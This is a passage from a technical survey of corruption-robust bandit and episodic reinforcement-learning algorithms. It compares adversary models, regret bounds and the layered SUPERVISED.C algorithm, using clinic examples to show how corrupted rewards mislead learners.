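Papers use different names for these adversaries. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) calls an adversary "medium" if it adapts to the past but acts before the draw, and "weak" if it is oblivious. It also calls tampering before the draw "corruption" and tampering after it "attacks". *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses "corruption" for tampering by an adversary that has seen both the action and its genuine reward.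 *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) uses "weak" and "strong" as this section does.

| Work | Setting | Learner's draw | Genuine outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Bandits and episodes | Hidden | Hidden |
| Lykouris and colleagues, 2019 model | Episodes | Hidden, but π_k visible | Hidden |
| Chen and colleagues, first adversary | Episodes | Hidden | Hidden |
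| Zhao and colleagues; 2018 bandit model | Bandits | Hidden | Visible for every action |
| Liu and colleagues, strong adversary | Linear bandits | Visible | Hidden |
| Chen and colleagues, second adversary | Episodes | Visible, with states and actions as they occur | Hidden |
| Wang and colleagues; He and colleagues | Bandits | Visible | Visible |
| Zhang and colleagues | Episodes | Each action visible as it occurs | Visible |

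### Two bounds for episodic learning

Chen and colleagues prove one bound for each kind of adversary. Their "non-cheated" adversary commits before the learner draws its policy, as in the 2019 model. Their "cheated" adversary may decide after seeing the drawn policy, or even after seeing the state and action at each step. They measure corruption by its size. C^r is the sum over all steps of the largest change to any state-action pair's reward, and C^p is the corresponding sum for transition probabilities.

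Against the non-cheated adversary, their algorithm treats each policy as an arm and never discards one for good. It sorts policies into groups by how good they look and picks at random which group to test in each episode. A group that runs in 1% of episodes therefore receives about 1% of the corruption on average. Let Δ be the gap in value between the best policy and the next best. Over K episodes, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, regret is of order

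S²A^{3/2}H² · min{√H, √(SA)} · min{√K, 1/Δ} + S²A²H² · C^p + SA · C^r + (C^p)²/H + C^pC^r/H²

Random testing no longer protects the learner if the adversary can see which policy the learner has drawn. For the cheated adversary, Chen and colleagues use an algorithm that eliminates policies permanently but widens its margins of error to allow for total corruption of order √(HK). Its regret is of order

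S²A^{3/2}H² · min{√H, √(SA)} · √K + (C^r)²/(SAH³) + SAH · (C^p)²

If the corruption exceeds the allowance, the algorithm may eliminate the best policy. But the square of the corruption is then larger than HK, the most any learner can lose, so a bound that includes this square still holds.

The two bounds differ most when only rewards are corrupted. The first then grows linearly with C^r and the second quadratically. Ignoring factors of S, A and H, reward corruption of 1,000 over a million episodes adds 1,000 to the first bound and a million to the second, which makes the second vacuous.

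When transitions are corrupt, both bounds contain a (C^p)² term, and its coefficient is SAH² times as large for the cheated adversary. Chen and colleagues explain how this term arises even in the non-cheated case. The adversary first distorts the learner's estimates without being noticed. It then corrupts the next stage so heavily that the learner has to restart it repeatedly while still relying on the distorted estimates.

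### An adversary that edits every step

Zhang and colleagues study the strongest adversary on the scale, in what they call the ε-contamination model. The adversary knows the nominal MDP and the algorithm, and it observes all past interactions. At each step it sees the current state, the action, and the reward and next state the environment produced. It may replace the reward with any real number and the next state with any state. The only limit is that it can do this in at most εK of the K episodes.

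This adversary can let the first part of an episode run normally and interfere only if it sees an opportunity. Earlier adversaries had to choose their strategy at the start of the episode, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a learner could still trick them by randomising.

They also let corruption grow in proportion to K. With ε = 1%, the square of the number of corrupted episodes exceeds K once K passes 10,000, so a bound with a squared corruption term becomes useless. They instead aim to find a policy whose value is close to the optimum, though no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than order ε in this model.

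Their first algorithm is the natural policy gradient (NPG), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. At each iteration, it runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and fits a linear function that predicts the future reward of each action. It then makes actions with higher predictions more likely. Let A be the number of actions and γ the discount factor. After a polynomial number of episodes, the average policy is within an expected error of order

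W · √(Aκε / (1 − γ)³)

of the optimum, up to logarithmic factors and a further error that the learner can make as small as it likes. The guarantee requires the following:

- Every policy's future reward is a linear function of known features, with a weight vector of length at most W.
- The learner can start episodes from a distribution that covers the states and actions the optimal policy needs. The number κ measures the coverage and is 1 in a very good case.
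- Genuine rewards have averages between 0 and 1 and a limited variance.
- False rewards also lie between 0 and 1.

The square root comes from the linear fit. If a fraction ε of the episodes in a batch are corrupt and their rewards are bounded, they can add an amount of order ε to the average squared error of the predictions. The loss in the policy's value depends on the size of the error, not its square, so it is of order √ε.

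Zhang and colleagues handle unbounded false rewards by replacing the ordinary fit with a robust one, and call the result the filtered policy gradient (FPG). The robust fit measures how strongly each data point pulls on the fitted weights, finds the direction in which these pulls vary most, and removes points that pull unusually hard in that direction until the variation is small enough. The fit's squared error is then of order √ε, and the policy's error is of order ε^(1/4).

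Leaving out the other factors, ε = 1% gives an error of 0.1 for NPG and about 0.32 for FPG. Those factors can be large. With two actions, γ = 0.9, κ = 1 and W = 10, and ignoring constants, the NPG bound is below the highest possible value of 10 only if fewer than one episode in 2,000 is corrupt. Neither algorithm needs ε as an input, but both need a good starting distribution. A version that explores for itself removes this need, but its error is of order d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features, and its settings depend on ε.

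### Timing and cost in linear bandits

Linear bandits are simple enough that theorists have worked out exactly how much a strong adversary gains. In a linear bandit, each action has d known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. For example, a clinic might describe each treatment by the doses of d drugs. The learner takes one action and receives one reward in each of T rounds.

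Liu and colleagues show that the difference between weak and strong adversaries is also a difference in how we count corruption. Consider a strong adversary that reacts to the learner's action. Before the round, it could write down what it would do in response to each action: "if the clinic prescribes A, change nothing; if it prescribes B, lower the reward by 1." This plan depends only on the past, so the adversary can commit to it before the draw without losing anything. The remaining question is how much the plan costs. Write ε_t(a) for the change planned for action a in round t, and a_t for the action the learner takes. The two measures are

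C = Σ_t |ε_t(a_t)|

C∞ = Σ_t max_a |ε_t(a)|

C counts only the change the learner encounters, while C∞ counts the largest change in the plan, whether or not it takes effect. A guarantee in terms of C is equivalent to one against a strong adversary, and a guarantee in terms of C∞ is equivalent to one against a weak adversary.

For the clinic that gives B to 1% of its 10,000 patients, C is about 100 and C∞ is 10,000 under the plan above. C is never larger than C∞, as He and colleagues point out, so a bound of 5C is stronger than a bound of 5C∞.

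The best achievable regret, up to logarithmic factors, is

- d√T + √d · C∞ against a weak adversary
- d√T + d · C against a strong adversary

Liu and colleagues proved the missing upper bound for the weak case. The other three bounds came from earlier work, including the upper bound for the strong case, which He and colleagues proved. With 25 features, a million rounds and a corruption budget of 10,000, the bounds are 75,000 in the weak case and 275,000 in the strong case, ignoring constants.

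### Waiting for the rare action

The difference between √d and d comes from how much influence one observation can have on an estimate. The learner in Liu and colleagues' algorithm draws each action a with probability p(a), and uses the results to estimate the reward of every action b. Let G = Σ_a p(a) · aaᵀ, where a stands for the action's column of features. An observation of action a enters the estimate for b with weight

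w = bᵀG⁻¹a

The algorithm chooses the probabilities so that bᵀG⁻¹b is at most d for every action b, so no weight is larger than d. The average of w² over the learner's draw equals bᵀG⁻¹b, so the average size of w is at most √d. A weak adversary fixes its corruption before the draw, so each unit of corruption has an average influence of at most √d. A strong adversary can wait for a round in which the weight is close to d.

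In the simplest case, the clinic prescribes d unrelated drugs with equal probability. An observation of drug B then has weight d in the estimate for B, and all other observations have weight zero. With 25 drugs, the adversary waits on average 25 rounds for each chance to use a weight of 25.

We can turn this into a lower bound for a clinic with A unrelated drugs and AC patients. If the clinic saw only failures, it would give at least one drug to no more than C patients on average. Suppose that drug cures everyone and the others cure no one. A strong adversary records a failure whenever a patient receives the good drug, which takes about C corrupted episodes. The clinic then sees only failures and misses about (A − 1)C recoveries. With ten drugs and C = 50, that is 450 recoveries among 500 patients. A weak adversary would have to corrupt all 500 episodes to hide the good drug, since any patient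 might receive it. Wang and colleagues prove that the extra regret in a multi-armed bandit is of order AC against a strong adversary with a known budget, compared with order C∞ against a weak one.

### Why a deterministic learner gives up the advantage

Only learners that randomise can achieve the lower rate for weak adversaries. Liu and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that every deterministic algorithm for linear bandits has worst-case regret of at least order d√T + d · C∞. A weak adversary can compute a deterministic learner's next action from the history, so it can follow the strong adversary's plan but keep only the change to that action. The learner's data stay the same, and the largest planned change in each round is the one the learner encounters. C∞ therefore equals C, and the lower bound for strong adversaries applies.

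This affects several existing algorithms that test actions in phases. They specify how many times to try each action in a phase but not in what order. A fixed order makes them deterministic, so the adversary can predict when to act, as it could with the clinic that tried B on every hundredth patient. Liu and colleagues' algorithm instead draws an action independently from the same distribution in every round of the phase.

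Against a strong adversary, randomising brings no such benefit. The algorithm of He et al. always picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and its regret of order d√T + dC is already the best possible rate. It gives less weight to observations of actions whose estimates are still uncertain, because false rewards for those actions would do the most damage.

### When the genuine rewards change too

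In adversarial linear bandits, an adaptive adversary chooses the d unknown weights and may change them every round. Algorithms for this problem usually divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it. For example, if the learner takes an action with probability 1% and the action's reward is 1, the estimate is 100 when the learner takes that action and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 1.

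Suppose a learner takes an action with probability 1% and estimates its value by dividing the observed reward by that probability. A weak adversary, which chooses its corruption before seeing the learner's action, can add one unit to this action's reward. This shifts the estimate by 100 with probability 1%, or by 1 on average. A strong adversary can wait until the learner takes the action, then shift the estimate by 100 with the same one unit of corruption.

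Liu and colleagues reached the best rate for weak adversaries in this setting too, but against strong ones their regret was of order √(d³T) + dC. In October 2026, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* improved this to d√T + dC, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With 25 features (d) and a million rounds (T), the first term falls from 125,000 to 25,000. The new algorithm gives each action a "radius" that never shrinks during the run, and the radii limit how far a false reward can move the estimates. It no longer relies on dividing by probabilities.

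The best rates are therefore the same for fixed and adversarial genuine rewards, under both weak and strong corruption. The learner has to know C to achieve the new bound. For a finite set of n actions, the regret is of order √(dT log n) + dC. The general result replaces an infinite set of actions with a fine grid whose size grows exponentially with d, so the method is not computationally efficient.

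### When the learner does not know the budget

Seeing the draw helps the adversary even more when the learner does not know how much corruption to expect. Against a weak adversary, the learner can still achieve regret that grows linearly with C∞. Liu and colleagues prove this with a general method due to Wei and colleagues, which worsens the bound by only a logarithmic factor. Against a strong adversary, no algorithm can achieve both regret of order √T on clean data and a linear dependence on an unknown C.

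A clinic with a million patients shows why. Drug A cures 50% of patients, and the clinic's regret is at most 1,000 recoveries if drug B cures 40% and no data are corrupt. Each patient on B means 0.1 fewer recoveries on average, so the clinic gives B to at most 10,000 patients on average. If B really cures 60%, an adversary that sees the drug and the outcome can turn a third of B's recoveries into failures, which makes the data look exactly as they would if B cured 40%. The clinic then still gives B to at most 10,000 patients on average and loses about 99,000 recoveries by giving A to the rest. The adversary needs to corrupt only about 2,000 episodes, or 0.2% of the total.

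The better a learner does on clean data, the less it tries the apparently worse drug, so this attack needs to corrupt fewer episodes. A weak adversary would have to corrupt at least 200,000 episodes to do the same, because it could not tell which patients would receive B.

In Wang and colleagues' formula for the trade-off, an algorithm that guarantees regret of order T^α + C^β without knowing C, where 1/2 ≤ α < 1, must have β ≥ 1/α. With the usual √T term, the corruption term must therefore be at least C², and their own algorithm achieves √(AT) + AC². The formula would allow a corruption term of C^(4/3) if regret on clean data rose to T^(3/4), but Wang and colleagues do not establish whether an algorithm can achieve this.

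### From bandits to episodes

Bandits are a special case of episodic problems, so the lower bounds for bandits also hold for episodic learning. If the adversary sees the learner's draws, a learner with regret of order √K on clean episodes cannot have regret that depends linearly on unknown corruption. The quadratic dependence on C^r in Chen and colleagues' bound for the cheated adversary is therefore unavoidable in terms of growth with K and C^r. Against a weak adversary, Wei and colleagues proved a linear bound for episodic learning with unknown corruption. Weak and strong adversaries therefore also differ in episodic problems when the learner does not know the budget, and the (C^p)² in Chen and colleagues' first bound can be avoided against a weak adversary.

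Before an episode, a strong adversary could plan its response to every possible sequence of states, actions and genuine outcomes. The episode would count as corrupted only if it reached a point where the plan called for a change. With a weak adversary, an episode counts as corrupted whenever the adversary's M_k differs from the nominal MDP, even if the learner never reaches the altered part. The strong adversary's plan can also depend on everything that has happened in the episode, so unlike M_k it need not be an MDP.

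The exact rates, √d and d, apply only to linear bandits, and Liu and colleagues leave open the corresponding question for more general decision problems. The question is open even for linear contextual bandits, in which the available actions change from round to round. In that setting, the best known upper bound on regret against a weak adversary includes a term d · C∞, but the lower bound has only √d · C∞.

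There is also no comparable result on how much an adversary gains within an episode by moving from the third level to the fourth or fifth. Chen and colleagues use the same bound whether the adversary sees only the drawn policy or also sees each state and action. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees hold at the fifth level, but the known lower bound is of order ε whether the adversary plans everything in advance or watches every step. It is therefore unclear whether the errors of order √ε and ε^(1/4) come from the adversary's extra information or from the limits of the two algorithms.

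## How a learner limits damage from episodes it cannot identify

A learner that cannot find the corrupted episodes can still limit how far they mislead it. It can widen its margins of error by as much as corruption could have shifted its averages. It can also set aside small random samples of its records, which few corrupted episodes are likely to enter. Lykouris and colleagues combined both ideas with optimistic exploration in SUPERVISED.C, the algorithm in their 2019 paper. It does not need to know C, and it works against an adversary that sees the learner's randomised policy but not the draw from it. (Adversaries that see the draw, described in the previous section, can defeat it.)

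### If the learner knows a limit on C

In a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, C false results can move the average of n results by at most C/n. Lykouris and colleagues (2018) therefore add C/n to the margin of error in active arm elimination.

In the clinic with a million one-visit patients, drug A cures 60% and drug B cures 50%. The adversary made the clinic drop A for good by falsifying the first 142 results, 71 for each drug. If the clinic adds 142/n to its margin, where n is the number of trials of each drug, the margin is about 2.5 after 71 trials of each. The drugs' average cure rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the clinic keeps both drugs.

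This protection reduces the number of recoveries even if nobody corrupts anything. With ordinary margins, the clinic needs about 7,000 trials of each drug to establish that B is worse, and loses about 700 recoveries in the process. With the wider margins, it needs about 12,000 trials and loses 1,200 recoveries. A very cautious clinic that allows for 10,000 corrupted episodes needs about 241,000 trials and loses 24,000 recoveries. If the clinic allows for fewer corrupted episodes than actually occur, the guarantee no longer holds.

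The same remedy works for UCBVI, the standard optimistic algorithm for MDPs. Let c̄ be a known upper limit on C. A corrupted episode can contain up to H visits to the same state-action pair. At each visit, the false reward and false next state together change the estimated remaining reward by at most H. The corrupted episodes can therefore shift the average by at most c̄H²/N(s,a), and the learner adds this amount to its bonus:

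b(s,a) = min{ H, 2H√(2 ln(64SAHT²/δ) / N(s,a)) + c̄H²/N(s,a) }

The square-root term accounts for random variation, as in ordinary UCBVI. The new term shrinks much faster as visits accumulate. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N grows only like ln N, the new term adds regret of order c̄SA, up to logarithms and powers of H, to the usual √(SAT).

### Small random samples

A learner that does not know the corruption level C could prepare for several levels at once. The 2018 algorithm runs about log₂ T copies of arm elimination, called layers. In each round it picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), giving any leftover probability to layer 1, and only the chosen layer records the result. If the adversary corrupts 100 rounds, layer 7 records an average of about 0.78 corrupted rounds (100/128), while layer 3 records an average of 12.5.

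Every layer widens its margins by only a small, logarithmic allowance, which is enough for layer 7 but may not be enough for layer 3. The algorithm therefore applies each layer's eliminations to all the layers below it, so when layer 7 drops a drug, layers 1 to 6 drop it too.

But the reliable layers learn slowly. Suppose the clinic has ten million patients and C = 100. Layer 7 needs about 10,400 trials of each drug to establish that B is worse, and it is used for only one patient in 128, so this takes about 2.7 million patients. The proof must cover the case where the lower layers prescribe B to nearly all of them, in which the clinic would lose about 270,000 recoveries. A clinic that knew C could use the wider margins instead and lose only about 1,200 recoveries.

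This delay is why C multiplies the regret in the 2018 bound. If a reliable layer needs n trials to rule out a drug, less reliable layers may keep prescribing it for about C × n rounds.

### Why elimination fails in long episodes

Elimination, which chooses evenly among the actions not yet ruled out, explores far too little in an MDP. Lykouris and colleagues prove this with a combination lock that has A actions at each of H steps and a reward of 1 for the complete combination.

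An empty lock with the same transitions but no reward anywhere produces the same data as this lock until the learner first completes the combination. Every action is optimal in the empty lock, so a learner with valid margins cannot rule any of them out. It therefore cannot rule out any action in the real lock before it finds the reward. Until then, it keeps choosing evenly among the actions and completes the combination with probability 1/A^H per episode.

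For any K up to A^H/4 episodes, the expected regret is at least K/8. With two actions and 20 steps, this bound holds for the first 262,144 episodes, by the end of which the expected regret is at least 32,768. The theorem holds however the margins are calculated, as long as they are valid with probability at least 1/2. The learner can have good estimates and still fail because it chooses evenly among actions. An optimistic learner using suitable estimates would reach the end of the lock efficiently.

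The layers in an MDP therefore need to be optimistic. But an optimistic learner stops choosing an action when another has a higher upper estimate, without collecting enough data to prove that the action is bad. It may therefore never be able to rule out that action for a less reliable layer.

### One episode of SUPERVISED.C

SUPERVISED.C stands for "supervised value iteration with corruptions". It runs ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers, each a version of UCBVI. For the two-visit clinic with 10,000 patients, T is 20,000, so there are 15 layers. Each layer has its own records of some episodes and can also use the records of all episodes.

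1. Starting with the top layer, the algorithm calculates an upper and a lower estimate of the remaining reward for every state, action and step. As in UCBVI, it works backwards from the last step.
2. For each state and step, the top layer lists the actions that could still be optimal. These are the actions whose upper estimate is at least as high as the best lower estimate. The layer below may choose only from this list. It makes its own estimates, shortens the list if it can, and passes it down, and so on to layer 1.
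3. Each layer proposes a policy that takes the action with the highest upper estimate among those the layer may use.
4. The episode begins in layer 1. At each step, including the first, a random draw either keeps the current layer or moves to a higher one, and the learner takes the action that this layer proposes.
5. When the episode ends, the algorithm adds the whole trajectory to the records of the last layer it reached.

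Suppose layer 7 estimates that starting a patient on X is worth between 0.70 and 0.95, and starting on Y between 0.55 and 0.69. It removes Y from the list because its upper estimate for Y is below its lower estimate for X. Layer 3 then has to prescribe X, even if many false results have led it to rate Y at 0.85. If layer 7's upper estimate for Y were 0.75, Y would stay on the list and layer 3 could wrongly prescribe it.

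The lists apply only to the next episode, so an action that a layer wrongly removes can return when the estimates improve. The 2018 algorithm, by contrast, eliminates an arm permanently.

The random draws in step 4 do not depend on the patient's state or rewards, so the learner could make them all before the episode starts. The draws specify which layer will choose at each step, and so determine a single deterministic policy. The distribution over these policies is the randomised policy π_k that the adversary sees.

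### Why layers change during an episode

Every layer faces the same choice in every round of a bandit, but layers that make different early choices in an MDP reach different states. Lykouris and colleagues call this trajectory mismatch.

Suppose the adversary has misled layer 1 into starting patients on Y, while layer 7 prefers X. If one layer controlled each whole episode, layer 7 would rarely choose the second drug for patients who had started on Y. It could learn from the shared records what condition Y leaves patients in. But if layer 1 also chose badly at the second visit, those records would contain little about how well a patient can do after Y with the right second drug. Layer 7 could not rule out a high value for Y, so layer 1 could keep prescribing it.

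SUPERVISED.C solves this by letting layer 7 take over partway through. From layer ℓ, the chance of moving to a higher layer n at any given step is

2^(−(n−ℓ)) / (2nH)

and the algorithm never moves back down during an episode. In the clinic, the chance of moving directly from layer 1 to layer 7 at a given visit is 1/1,792. Since about 90% of patients have their first visit under layer 1, about one patient in 2,000 has a first visit under layer 1 and a second under layer 7. These patients give layer 7 the data it lacks, from the states that layer 1's choices lead to.

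The chance of leaving a layer at any one step is at most 1/(4H), so a layer that takes over keeps control until the end of the episode with probability at least 3/4. The paper's proof uses the weaker bound of 1/e. Keeping control matters because layer 7 needs data on the results of its whole remaining plan, which one isolated action would not provide.

The schedule also keeps the higher layers' samples small. An episode ends in layer ℓ with probability at most 2^(−ℓ) for every layer above the first. In the clinic, about 82% of episodes end in layer 1 and about one in 800 ends in layer 7, well below the bound of one in 128.

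### Two bonuses for two sets of records

Each layer calculates its estimates twice, from its own records and from all records. Write N_ℓ(s,a) for the number of visits to a state-action pair in layer ℓ's own records, and N(s,a) for the number in all records. The bonus for the layer's own records is

b_own(s,a) = min{ H, 2H√(2 ln(64SAHT³/δ) / N_ℓ(s,a)) + 2H² ln(16ℓ²/δ) / N_ℓ(s,a) }

and the bonus for all records is

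b_all(s,a) = min{ H, 2H√(2 ln(64SAHT²/δ) / N(s,a)) + 2^ℓ H² / N(s,a) }

The cap of H applies because the total reward in an episode cannot exceed H. In both formulas, the square-root term accounts for random variation. The logarithm is there because the margin has to hold for all states, actions and steps throughout the run. The extra factor of T in the first formula accounts for the number of layers.

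The last term in each formula allows for corruption. It has the same form as c̄H²/N in the simpler algorithm, with a different value in place of c̄. For its own records, layer ℓ allows for 2 ln(16ℓ²/δ) corrupted episodes, since random sampling should have kept most corrupted episodes out. Sampling doesn't protect the full records, so the layer allows for 2^ℓ corrupted episodes in those.

The table shows these allowances for C = 100 and δ = 0.1.

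| Layer | Expected corrupted episodes in its own records, at most | Allowance for its own records | Allowance for all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 17.9 | 128 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 19.4 | 1,024 |

Layer 7 is the lowest layer whose allowances are both large enough, because 2⁷ = 128 is the first power of two that is at least 100. Layer 3 allows for only 8 corrupted episodes in the full records, which contain 100. Its allowance for its own records is above the expected number, but not by enough to be safe. (One line of the paper gives the condition for a robust layer as ℓ ≥ C, which would mean layer 100 here. The proofs use 2^ℓ ≥ C.)

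The algorithm uses the smaller of the two upper estimates and the larger of the two lower ones. The full records are usually better for states that every layer visits often, because they contain far more data. A layer's own records help most for states that the other layers seldom reach. Suppose H = 2 and 500 of the 600 recorded visits to some state-action pair are in layer 7's own records. The allowance for corruption is then 128 × 4/600 = 0.85 with the full records, but only 17.9 × 4/500 = 0.14 with layer 7's own.

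### Why the adversary cannot aim at a layer

Before each episode, the adversary can compute from π_k how likely each policy is, and it may have inferred from past trajectories which layers controlled them. But it has to decide whether to corrupt the episode before the learner draws the layers, so no matter what it knows, an episode it corrupts has at most a 1/128 chance of entering layer 7's records.

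If the adversary saw the draw first, it could corrupt only the episodes that will end in layer 7. A run of 10,000 patients has about 12 of these, so corrupting those 12 could falsify all of layer 7's own records. Without seeing the draw, the adversary has to corrupt at least 128 episodes on average for each one that ends in layer 7.

Lemma 4.12 of the paper turns this average into a bound that holds with high probability. With probability at least 1 − δ/4, every layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C has at most

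2H ln(16ℓ²/δ)

corrupted steps in its own records, at every point in the run. Since an episode has H steps, this is equivalent to 2 ln(16ℓ²/δ) whole episodes, which is the allowance in the layer's bonus.

The proof goes through the episodes one at a time, like the coin-toss argument of Gupta and colleagues. As before, c_k is 1 if the adversary corrupts episode k. Let Z_k be 1 if the episode ends in layer ℓ and 0 otherwise. The number of corrupted episodes in the layer's records is then the sum of the products Z_k c_k. The adversary fixes c_k before the learner draws the layers, so each product has expected value at most 2^(−ℓ)c_k.

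Adding these expected values over the run gives at most 2^(−ℓ)C, which is at most 1 for a robust layer. The products are not independent, so the proof uses the Azuma–Bernstein inequality, which does not require independence. Write L = ln(16ℓ²/δ). The inequality bounds the number of corrupted episodes in the records by

2^(−ℓ)C + √(2 · 2^(−ℓ)C · L) + 2L/3

For layer 7 with C = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 10.5, which the lemma rounds up to 2L, or 17.9. The ℓ² inside the logarithm makes the permitted failure probability smaller for higher layers, so the total over all layers stays below δ/4.

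These limits are generous. If the adversary had chosen its 100 episodes in advance and each had a 1/128 chance of ending in layer 7, the probability of four or more ending there would be less than 1%.

The method can still work when the adversary corrupts more episodes. The adversary would have to corrupt at least 2,304 episodes on average to put 18 corrupted episodes into layer 7's records. With C = 2,304, the proof relies on layer 12 instead of layer 7, and layer 12's share of the episodes is at most 1/4,096. The learner does not need to know which layer the proof relies on, because every layer restricts the ones below it from the start.

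### Comparing the records with imagined clean data

A limit on the number of corrupted records does not directly imply that a layer's estimates are accurate, because the usual results about averages apply to data from the nominal MDP, and these records also include corrupted data. Analyzing only the uncorrupted episodes would not help, because an adaptive adversary can bias that set by choosing which episodes to corrupt.

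Lykouris and colleagues instead replace the corrupted outcomes with imagined ones from the nominal MDP. At each step of a corrupted episode, they keep the learner's state and action, but set the reward to its nominal expected value and draw a new next state from the nominal transition probabilities. The real episode still continues from the state that the adversary chose, so each imagined state is used for only one transition. The learner could not construct these data, which exist only in the proof, because it knows neither the nominal MDP nor which episodes are corrupt.

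Replacing the outcomes of corrupted episodes avoids the bias from discarding them. In the earlier example of a drug that cures half of all patients, discarding the corrupted episode raised the expected average to 0.625. If we instead replace its result with the nominal expected reward, both patients always count and the expected average is 0.5, the true rate.

The proof then bounds the error in two parts:

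|real estimate − true value| ≤ |real estimate − imagined estimate| + |imagined estimate − true value|

The square-root term in the bonus covers the difference between the imagined estimate and the true value, which is due only to chance. The allowance for corruption covers the difference between the real and imagined estimates, which comes only from outcomes in corrupted episodes.

In the earlier example, the adversary sent 10 of the first 20 patients on X to the "worse" state, which lowered the estimated value of starting with X to 0.66. In the imagined data, those 10 transitions are replaced with fresh draws that have an 80% chance of improvement, so about 16 of the 20 patients improve and the estimate is 0.82, a difference of 0.16. Even without knowing what the adversary did, we could have bounded this difference at 0.5, because 10 of the 20 transitions were false and a second visit is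 worth between 0 and 1. The paper's general limit, CH²/N, would be 2 here. It is larger because it covers cases where the same state-action pair occurs at every step of an episode.

When both bonuses are large enough, the true optimal value lies between a layer's lower and upper estimates, so the layer never removes an optimal action from the list. By induction from the top layer down, this holds for every layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C. With C = 100, the list still contains the best action when it reaches layer 6. But the estimates in layers 1 to 6 may be false, so those layers may fail to choose the best action or may wrongly remove it from the lists they pass down.

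### How much the fragile layers can lose

Layer 7's list limits how bad a lower layer's choice can be. If layer 1 takes an action that is still on the list, layer 7's upper estimate for that action is at least as high as its best lower estimate. The loss from taking the action is therefore at most the gap between layer 7's upper and lower estimates for it, plus the corresponding gap for the value of the state. Both gaps are small when layer 7's estimates are precise.

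These gaps reflect the uncertainty that layer 7 would encounter if it took over from that point and followed its own policy to the end. They shrink only as the learner collects data on such continuations. The switching schedule produces them, but only rarely. The proof compares how often the learner visits each state-action pair in the actual episodes with how often it would do so if layer 7 always took over at a given step. For episodes that end in layer 7 or below, the second figure can be larger than the first by a factor of at most

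4e · CH · log₂(2C)

The factor C arises because a layer that tolerates C corrupted episodes gets control only about once in C episodes. The factor H arises because the switch may have to happen at one particular step. The proof multiplies the loss on clean data by both factors. Episodes that end in a layer above 7 avoid the factor C for two reasons. That layer's estimates are valid, and given that the episode ended there, the layer is much more likely to have been in control early in the episode.

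### The regret bound and its weak point

According to the main theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constants and logarithms, the per-episode regret of SUPERVISED.C is at most

min{ CH³√(SAT), CH⁴ · G } + H⁶A(S²C + SC²)

where C is at least 1 and G, the "gap complexity", measures how hard it is to distinguish good actions from bad ones. The gap of an action is the loss from taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. G adds up H/gap over all state-action pairs that are never optimal, then adds H² times the number of optimal pairs divided by the smallest gap.

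In the two-visit clinic, starting with Y has a gap of 0.14. At the second visit, the wrong drug has a gap of 0.3 for an improving patient and 0.2 for a worse one. If we count each state only at the visit where it occurs, G is about 117 and does not depend on the number of patients. By comparison, √(SAT) is about 3,500 after a million patients and keeps growing. So for a fixed C, regret grows only logarithmically if the gaps are not too small.

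The bound is more informative about long-run growth than about runs of realistic size. With a million patients, C = 1 and δ = 0.1, the terms multiplied by H⁶ come to about 8 million with logarithms included, even without constants, while the clinic could lose at most 2 million. Lykouris and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the dependence on H.

A more basic weakness is that the worst-case guarantee includes the product of C and √T. When C reaches √T, this product equals T, the largest possible loss. With a million two-visit episodes, √T is about 1,400, so the guarantee is useless once the adversary corrupts 0.14% of the episodes, even ignoring every other factor. The separate C² term also reaches T when C reaches √T.

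If only the worst case matters, the simpler algorithm with a fixed allowance does better, as the paper acknowledges. With c̄ set to √(T/(SA)), about 577 in this example, its regret is of order √(SAT), or about 3,500, for any C up to 577, ignoring logarithms and powers of H. For C = 100, the corresponding term for SUPERVISED.C is about 350,000. The simpler algorithm has no guarantee when C is above 577, but the bound for SUPERVISED.C is then larger than the greatest possible loss.

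SUPERVISED.C has the advantage when the gaps are large and C is small but unknown. To get logarithmic regret, the simpler algorithm has to keep its allowance to about ln T, which is 14 or 15 in this example, so it has no guarantee if the adversary corrupts 20 episodes. SUPERVISED.C has a bound for every C, and that bound is small when C is small.

SUPERVISED.C also has an advantage in linear MDPs, where there may be infinitely many states but the rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features. The simpler algorithm's regret bound there includes a term of order c̄√(dT), so a large allowance c̄ raises the bound even on clean data. The bound for SUPERVISED.C contains C²√(dT) and becomes useless once C reaches about T^(1/4). If the simpler algorithm sets c̄ to T^(1/4) to match this tolerance, its bound is of order T^(3/4) however little corruption there is. With T = 100 million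 and a small constant C, the simpler algorithm's bound is about a million and SUPERVISED.C's is about 10,000, ignoring other factors.

The 2019 paper left open whether a learner that does not know the amount of corruption, C, could avoid a bound that multiplies C by √T in tabular MDPs, which have finitely many states and actions. Chen and colleagues later proved that it can, with a bound that adds a corruption term to √T.

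## How corruption is measured and how much loss is unavoidable

The bound for SUPERVISED.C depends on the number of corrupted episodes, while Chen and colleagues' bound depends on the total size of the changes. These two measures can differ a thousandfold, so the bounds can't be compared until one measure is chosen.

### Counting episodes and measuring changes

Counting is the simplest measure. Each corrupted episode adds 1 to C, however small the change.

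Chen and colleagues keep the separate totals for rewards and transitions introduced earlier. Episode k adds these amounts to them:

c^r_k = Σ_h max_{s,a} |r_k(s,a,h) − r(s,a)|

c^p_k = Σ_h max_{s,a} Σ_{s′} |p_k(s′|s,a,h) − p(s′|s,a)|

Moving 10% of patients from "improving" to "worse" changes two probabilities by 0.1 each, so it adds 0.2 to c^p.

Wei and colleagues combine the two kinds of change in one number. They use the Bellman operator, which is one step of the backward calculation in dynamic programming: given a value V for each next state, it returns the expected reward plus the expected V. They divide all rewards by H, so that a whole episode is worth at most 1, and define

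c_k = H · max_{s,a} max_V |(𝒯V)(s,a) − (𝒯_kV)(s,a)|

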